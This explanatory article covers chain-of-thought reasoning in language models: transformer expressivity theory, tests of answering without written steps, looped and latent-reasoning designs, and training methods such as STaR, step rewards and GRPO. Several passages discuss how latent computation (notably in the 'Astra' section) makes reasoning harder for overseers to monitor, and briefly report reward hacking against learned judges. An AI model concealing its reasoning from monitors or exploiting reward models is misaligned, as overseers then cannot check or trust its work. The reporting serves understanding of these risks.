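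With larger numbers of tokens, a transformer can be made to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a tape. The transformer needs only one token per machine step, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, then looks for the most recent token that wrote there. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can imitate any Turing machine.

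Roughly n² + t² steps are enough for an ordinary computer to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens. Written steps therefore don't let a model compute anything that a conventional program can't.

The n² construction needs on the order of a million tokens for a network of one-way links that takes 1,000 tokens to describe. That is far more than the tens of thousands that OpenAI gives as the upper end for its models. Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer tokens may be enough for this problem, but that running a large model a polynomial number of times is likely to be impractical in general.

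These results assume that the numbers in the network become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. The constructions also assume that attention averages exactly over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, and that the layers normalise their inputs in a slightly more general way than standard models do. The limits on what transformers can solve hold with or without these changes to the layers.

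The claim that written steps are necessary also depends on an unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve the five-object problem with about n tokens. To conclude that it can't do so without them, they have to assume that TC0 doesn't contain every problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Nearly everyone in the field believed this at the time. The benefit of polynomially many tokens likewise depends on TC0 being smaller than P.

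Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the derivation. Assuming the same conjecture, a transformer that answers directly would have to grow in size faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. They extended the result for written derivations to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. Dynamic programming can find, for instance, the smallest number of edits that turn one word into another. Each entry in the table depends on earlier entries, so the chain can list them in order.

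Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), proved that T written steps let a transformer solve any problem that a circuit with T components can solve. They also showed that without written steps, transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC0, an even smaller class whose circuits cannot count. For these transformers, the benefit of written steps doesn't depend on a conjecture. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a list contains an odd number of ones, which a transformer can do easily by writing a few steps per item.

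### Being able to represent a solution is not the same as learning it

Each positive result shows that some setting of the parameters lets the transformer solve the problem, but not that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their negative results do not have this limitation, because training cannot teach a model to solve a problem that no setting solves. Feng and colleagues trained models on their tasks and found that the models failed to learn to answer directly but learned from worked examples to produce correct derivations. This supports the theory, though only for small models and tasks chosen to fit it.

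Failures without written steps don't always come from too little depth either. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked them to combine two facts in a direct answer. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. Both cases require two lookups and use the same number of layers, so the difference must come from how the model learned the facts. This fits the evidence in the previous section about facts that rarely appear together.

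### A proof that needs no conjecture

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), proved a limit for a single pass that holds whatever the truth about TC0. Their task is, roughly, to follow a chain of lookups. The prompt defines several functions, and the model has to apply the first to a starting value, the second to the result, and so on. As Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, states the theorem, a transformer with L layers cannot do L such steps in one pass if

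H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

H is the number of attention operations, or heads, that run in parallel in each layer, d is the number of values each head outputs per token, p is the number of bits per value, and n is the prompt length. The left side is the number of bits that attention in one layer can deliver to a token. The task becomes exponentially easier if the model can write down its intermediate results.

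The condition holds for any fixed model once the prompt is long enough, but the required length is far longer than any real prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, 28 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, so the left side of the condition is 57,344. Kurtulush calculates that the prompt would need about 10^(10^34) tokens for the theorem to apply, and about 10^(10^78) for the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B. The number of layers contributes most to the required length because it appears in an exponent of an exponent. By the same formula, even a two-layer network as wide as Qwen-2.5-7B would need a prompt of about 10^1218 tokens.

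The theorem proves that writing steps gives an advantage in principle, but it cannot explain a wrong answer to a prompt of a few hundred tokens. Kurtulush uses it only to motivate experiments at ordinary lengths, in which direct answers became less accurate as problems needed more sequential steps.

### How much can current models do without writing?

Direct answers have become much more accurate since 2022, when PaLM got 17.9% on GSM8K. Kurtulush limited Qwen-2.5-32B, a much smaller model, to 32 tokens per answer, and it got 39.9% right. An answer of several tokens takes several passes, so such tests measure what a model can do with no room for working rather than in exactly one pass.

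Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has run several such tests on commercial models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) reports that, without writing any steps, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition mathematics problems, and 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt converted such scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Opus 4.5 reached 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months. A language model estimated how long people would take on each problem, so the trend is more trustworthy than the number of minutes.

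*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tests chains of facts instead of calculations. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but answer only "radon".

| Model | Two facts to combine | Three facts to combine |
|---|---|---|
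| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Accuracy drops sharply with one more lookup, even though a large model should easily have enough layers for three. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. These questions also use facts the models already know, so they are easier than questions about the invented facts in the earlier fine-tuning study.

The largest jump so far came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured the model's time horizon on competition mathematics without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase is about three doublings, which would take more than two years at the pace Greenblatt found. The institute had limited time for testing and warned that the result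 might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

A time horizon of half an hour measures how hard the problems are for people, so it does not show that the model fits half an hour of human reasoning into one pass. The network's own method may take far fewer serial steps. People work mostly one step at a time, but a network can try several approaches in parallel, recall a result that a person would have to derive, or recognise a type of problem from thousands of similar ones.

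### Looped layers and latent reasoning

Developers can also make a single pass deeper. Adding layers does this, but it also adds parameters. A looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth, runs the same block of layers several times before outputting a token, and each run takes the previous run's output as its input. This increases the number of sequential operations without adding parameters. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and describes several open models that use it.

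In latent reasoning, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer directly into the next pass, without turning it into a token. It can then carry far more than 17 bits from one pass to the next, for thousands of passes. Because these passes produce no text, a reader can't see the intermediate steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a way to compare such designs. Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they count the longest sequence of operations that does not pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, this is roughly

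layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up, where width is the number of values in each token's list. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. For a looped model, they multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops, and for latent reasoning, the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps:

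| Design | Operations in sequence with no readable text in between |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once per token | 5,160 |
| The same 60 layers, run twice per token | 10,320 |
| 1,000 latent steps through the original 60 layers | about 5.2 million |

Looping twice makes the example model as deep as one with 120 separate layers, so a looped model's depth can be well within the ordinary range. According to Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues work, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over the years. The measure has flaws. For example, it gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long sequences of tiny calculations that the measure's creators consider unimportant.

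### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique improved the model's performance but left less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique was recurrent depth and that the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". A model that does more computation within each pass can write down fewer steps. Many AI safety researchers were alarmed, since developers read models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour.

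Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly the next day that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If this paraphrase is accurate, they acknowledged that Astra loops some of its layers. They did not say how many layers it loops or how many times, and Pachocki promised more information about the architecture later.

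If he counts depth in the usual way, his statement rules out a model that does most of its reasoning without text, because latent reasoning over hundreds of steps would multiply depth by hundreds. But he gave no figure for GPT-4, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the number of operations from the ratio.

Doubling a network's depth can also help some tasks more than others. If a task has to proceed one step at a time, doubling the depth doubles the number of steps that fit into a pass. If the network can combine instructions in pairs, as with the five objects, doubling the rounds from 10 to 20 extends the list it can handle from about a thousand instructions to about a million. Redwood Research notes that open models would take years to double their depth at the recent pace. By comparison, a chain of 1,000 written tokens multiplies the number of sequential steps available by about 1,000.

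It is unclear whether looping explains Astra's unusual ability to answer without steps. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant reason why Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but calls the cause unclear. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the change to the models becoming more intelligent rather than to their architecture. Raschka also sees no evidence that looping is responsible for Astra's shorter chains, and thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Both explanations could be true, and a jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would fit either. Separating them would require training the same model with and without loops and comparing the direct answers.

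## How do prompts and training get a model to write useful steps?

In plain chain-of-thought prompting, the model chooses the steps as it writes them. The worked examples in the prompt show what a solution looks like, but not how to divide up the new problem. From 2022 on, researchers tried to get better steps, first by changing the prompt or the sampling and then by training the model. Training has largely replaced the special prompts, and reasoning models now divide up problems, try alternatives and check results without being prompted to.

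### Listing the subproblems first

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model break a problem into subproblems as a separate task before solving it. Their prompt first shows examples of such breakdowns, and the model then lists the subproblems for the new problem. Software gives the model these subproblems one at a time, from the easiest up to the original question, and adds each answer to the context before giving the next subproblem.

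One of their tests asks for the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". With least-to-most prompting, the model has already worked out "ke" for the first two words and only has to add the "g". The examples in the prompt had two or three words, and the test lists were longer:

| Words in the list | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
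| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

If errors were independent, the plain chain's accuracy per word would be about 96% on lists of four and 91% on lists of twelve, while accuracy with least-to-most prompting would stay at about 98%. So longer lists made each step of the plain chain harder, while the least-to-most subproblems stayed nearly as easy. Increasing the number of examples to eight raised the plain chain's accuracy on lists of twelve to only 38.4%, still below that of least-to-most prompting.

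The method's best-known result comes from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. In its hardest version, the test sequences are longer than those in the training data. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates each part with the earlier translations included in the prompt. Using this method with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, Zhou and colleagues got 99.7% right, compared with 16.2% for a plain chain of thought and 16.7% for direct answers.

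The researchers used 14 examples of translation and 8 of decomposition, whereas specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples. But SCAN suits the method unusually well. Few real problems have a grammar like SCAN's, which generates all the commands from only 20 rules. The researchers chose translation examples that cover the meaning of all the commands, and the model had to apply a way of dividing commands that people had already worked out.

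### Sampling many chains and taking a vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer, which approximates choosing the answer with the highest total probability across all possible chains.

With the same prompts and no further training, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for code-davinci-002. The 20-billion-parameter UL2, which rarely reached the right answer, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

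Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains the model considered more probable. Weighting by raw probability lowered PaLM's score to 59.9%. Sampling already favours probable chains, so this weighting counts their probability twice, and it also penalises long chains heavily. Adjusting for length brought the score back to 74.1%, because all the chains then had nearly the same weight. They concluded that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions.

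Voting across sampled chains helps when wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of chains end in the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 5%, the right answer nearly always wins. If one wrong answer gets 40%, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

Reasoning models have made worked examples in the prompt mostly unnecessary and voting less important. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that worked examples consistently made R1 worse, and advises users to simply describe the problem. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, a vote over 64 samples raised the score of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single chain. DeepSeek attributes this difference to the fact that samples in a vote are independent, while later attempts within a long chain can build on earlier ones. Voting still raised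 R1's score to 86.7%, but it used many times more tokens.

### Training on solutions that people wrote

The simplest training method is to fine-tune a model on worked solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 GSM8K solutions. With five examples in the prompt and a vote over 96 samples, the original model got 41.5% of the problems wrong. Fine-tuning reduced this to 22.3%.

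The drawback is that people have to write the solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that human-written solutions may not be the best form for a model to learn from. People usually leave out the checking and the failed attempts, so a model that imitates their solutions gets no practice in either.

### Training on the model's own successes

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, replaced most of the human solutions with the model's own. They needed only a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. Their procedure is a loop:

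1. The model writes a chain and an answer for every question, with the worked examples in its prompt.
2. The program keeps the chains that ended in the right answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it gets the right answer as a hint and writes a chain leading to it. If the chain does reach that answer, the program keeps it and removes the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.
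4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept in this round, and the improved model starts the next round.

They tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J got 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The loop brought it to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, got 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers. On GSM8K the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%, about half of what Cobbe and colleagues had achieved by training a different model of the same size on human-written solutions.

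Discarding the failures has a precise meaning. Suppose a chain earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to change the parameters to raise the average reward is then

average over sampled chains of: reward × gradient of log P(chain, answer | question)

Adjusting the parameters in the direction of the gradient makes this chain and answer more probable. Chains with a reward of 0 add nothing to the average, and those with a reward of 1 count as ordinary training examples. So the loop is an approximate form of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

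The method has two weaknesses, which later methods share. One is that the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. Without hints, GPT-J learned addition in stages, doing poorly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Hints let it learn several lengths at once, and after one round with them, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%.

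The other weakness is that a right answer doesn't guarantee a right chain. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time, and some of the model's chains there mentioned the question's topic without giving a reason for the answer. Sampling at a higher temperature to collect more correct answers made this worse. On addition, the model's written steps became meaningless and it stopped improving. Researchers still use the method for comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026), which takes it as its main baseline, notes that training for accuracy in this way often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

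### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, so one remedy is to check the steps. Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. The team used these marks to train a reward model, a second network that scores text, to estimate whether the steps so far are correct. They trained another reward model only on whether the final answer was right. They used such models to give rewards in training and to choose among 96 sampled solutions.

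They counted wrong final answers and, among solutions with a right answer, those with at least one wrong step:

| Trained on human solutions first? | Reward in later training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Yes | No later training | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| No | Final answer | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
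| Yes | Final answer | Reward model trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Each step | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show that feedback on answers alone led to about as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but with more faulty steps. The paper's main comparison is between 12.4% and 3.8% faulty solutions. That difference seems to come mostly from the human solutions, because a model first trained on them and then rewarded only for final answers reached a similar 3.7%. The step figures are also noisy, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if a solution counts as faulty only when both annotators found a mistake, and 22.8% if one annotator was enough.

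The reward model trained on answer labels unexpectedly gave scores that agreed better with the annotators' judgements of the steps than with those labels. On grade-school problems, recognising sound steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right.

On harder problems, step labels made a clearer difference. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. One doubtful step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give a score of about 0.18.

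When this reward model chose among many sampled solutions, the system solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On science and mathematics exams published after the model's training data, it got 72.9% with 100 samples per problem, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large reward model in place of human annotators. Training on step labels again gave better results. But the team used the rewards only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the result does not show that step rewards teach a model to write better solutions.

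Labels from people are expensive, and later methods don't use them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd. It cuts a solution off after some step, has a model complete it many times, and scores the step by the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 completions reach it, the step scores 0.75. Another method, PRIME, derives step rewards from labels on final answers alone. The signal in both methods still comes from the final answer, so Math-Shepherd would give a good score to a wrong step that the model usually corrects later.

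DeepSeek tried step rewards and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. The company also found that a model trained against a learned judge ends up exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise argues that a reward model for steps, being a learned judge, brings back the problem that answer checking had removed. The paper proposes checking steps with a program instead, which only works where someone can state precisely what a correct step is. It also cites recent work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools rather than human labels.

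### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

DeepSeek instead used a program to check only the answer. A reward that a program or an answer key can confirm is called a verifiable reward. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the model gets 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. This reward is clearer than one based on human preferences, which are subjective. But it leaves out whatever a program cannot easily check, so DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its training problems.

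The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained only to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The prompt used a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

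For each question, the current model writes a group of 16 chains with answers. The training program then calculates how much better or worse each one did than the rest of its group. For chain i with reward rᵢ, this number, the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here is a group of four for the cafeteria problem (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought), leaving out the reward for tags:

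| Chain | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| 23 − 20 = 4, then 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 23 + 6 = 29 | 29 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 and each wrong one scores −1. If only the first answer had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the one success would score +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A success therefore counts for more when it is rare. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the group provides no training signal for that question.

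The training program makes every token in a chain more probable if the chain's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the second chain, two errors cancel out, and training reinforces both. In the third, training makes the correct step 23 − 20 = 3 less probable, along with the mistake that follows. Much of this averages out over many samples, because correct steps lead to right answers more often than wrong ones do. But the procedure doesn't remove a bad step that regularly leads to a right answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe it as training with "no guarantees of trace correctness" and object to calling such text thoughts.

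The full formula keeps each update small. For every chain, training tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

where ρ is the probability of the chain under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good chain has become 1 + ε times as probable, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further in the same update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model change a great deal over the whole run.

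The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, uses a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from a partly written chain. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is especially hard for long chains, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO doesn't need these predictions because it compares complete chains within a group.

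### What changed during R1-Zero's training

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, sampling about 5.3 million chains in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote over 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy improved most on the hardest problems, from about 55% to 90%.

The chains also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. Presumably chains that included checks and second attempts ended in right answers more often, so training made them more probable. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. When DeepSeek tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their responses also grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

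Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200 because the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at that step. The word "wait" also became much more common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this sudden rise as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. The higher limit may have contributed, since a model that can write more tokens can make more second attempts.

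R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of chains in a conversational style. To make these, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains, a language model rewrote more, and people checked the results. The team then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward made performance slightly worse. R1 often writes "I" because DeepSeek preferred chains that sound like a person thinking. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much.

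DeepSeek also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, because no program can check those. It added them only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming problems fell.

Automated trial and error predates DeepSeek's R1-Zero, since STaR had already rewarded chains for their final answers. The two differed in the size of the base model and the number of samples, and R1-Zero learned to avoid failed chains, which STaR discarded. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls automated trial and error DeepSeek's major innovation and quotes a researcher who considers R1 "quite influential". Kambhampati and colleagues cite an argument that even R1-Zero's form of reinforcement learning is closely related to fine-tuning on examples.

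### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Training like R1-Zero's clearly makes models solve more problems on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this chance is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256.

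A model can therefore improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Take two problems, with invented probabilities:

| | Solves problem A per attempt | Solves problem B per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256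 fell. The team concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but can also make them lose some of those solutions.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck, so the team read the chains behind the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, lucky guesses are very unlikely, and the results looked the same. The trained models still fell behind after the researchers raised those models' temperature to restore variety, so less varied output explained only part of the loss.

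Other parts of the argument are weaker. The claim that the base model can already produce the trained model's solutions rests partly on a test of the probability it assigns to them, which used only 16 responses to each of two problems. The mathematics models had also trained mostly on GSM8K and MATH problems, on a far smaller scale than R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model solve problems its base model can't. DeepSeek reports that R1 solves 90.0% of the AIME problems within 64 attempts, but gives no such figure for the base model, so its results don't answer this question either.

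*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that base models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which hard questions and a reliable checker can bring out, though it also talks of self-evolution. It says that the base model had been trained on a significant amount of reasoning text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out the influence of earlier reasoning models, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. So the improvement doesn't depend on copying a reasoning model, though pass@1 can't show whether the ability was new.

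The advantage formula gives a reason to expect the pattern Yue's team found. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and the model can learn nothing from nearly every group. It has to improve on such problems indirectly, by learning from easier ones that make the first success more likely. The early experiments with addition show that this can happen, since GPT-J learned longer sums after mastering shorter ones.

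Fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains, called distillation, is another way past the limit. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek tried both kinds of training on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. It scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's chains.

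*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines teacher guidance with reinforcement learning. It uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base, but weaker evidence that rewards alone can. The teacher may have supplied the new solutions, much as the hints did in STaR.

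The distinction matters less in practice than in theory. Nobody can use one right answer among 256 without a way to recognise it. Errors also compound over a long task, so training that only made existing abilities more reliable could still make a practically impossible task feasible. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem like A in the table above, it gets ten in a row right about once in 170,000 attempts. With a 90% chance on each problem, it does so about 35% of the time.

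## On which tasks do written steps raise accuracy, and by how much?

Written steps help most in mathematics and other tasks with exact rules, where they often raise accuracy by tens of percentage points. On questions about facts or common sense, the gain is usually a few points or nothing. The measured gain also depends on how researchers get models to answer without steps for comparison, because many models write out their working even when told not to.

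### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

Chain-of-thought prompts raise accuracy mainly on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks, according to *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The team searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. The team did not count this small difference as a success, because a chain of thought takes more computation, which could instead be spent on combining direct answers to several prompts.

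They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They called a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system. Multiplying 12 by 4 qualifies, but asking where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day does not. Murder mysteries fall in between, because the rule that the murderer has a motive, the means and an opportunity is formal, but recognising a motive in a story takes common sense.

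The results for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, show the pattern:

| Test | What it asks for | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 35.2% | 73.3% | 38.1 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 58.8% | 95.8% | 37.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mostly algorithmic and logical puzzles | 64.5% | 84.6% | 20.1 |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | 70.8% | 87.6% | 16.8 |
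| ContextHub | Simple logical deductions | 49.0% | 59.3% | 10.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 83.4% | 87.5% | 4.1 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense about short sentences | 86.5% | 89.7% | 3.2 |
| StrategyQA | Everyday questions that need several facts | 85.5% | 84.5% | −1.0 |

Some smaller models gained even more on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, rose from 18.5% to 85.4%. The team also tested 182 combinations of a model and a dataset on knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, and the gain was statistically significant in 59. Of these, 26 were on MMLU or its harder version, MMLU Pro.

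To find out why MMLU scores improved at all, the researchers checked whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which usually indicates a calculation. About a tenth of the questions met this condition, and they accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points GPT-4o gained in this analysis. GPT-4o therefore gained about 23 points on these questions and 2 points on the rest.

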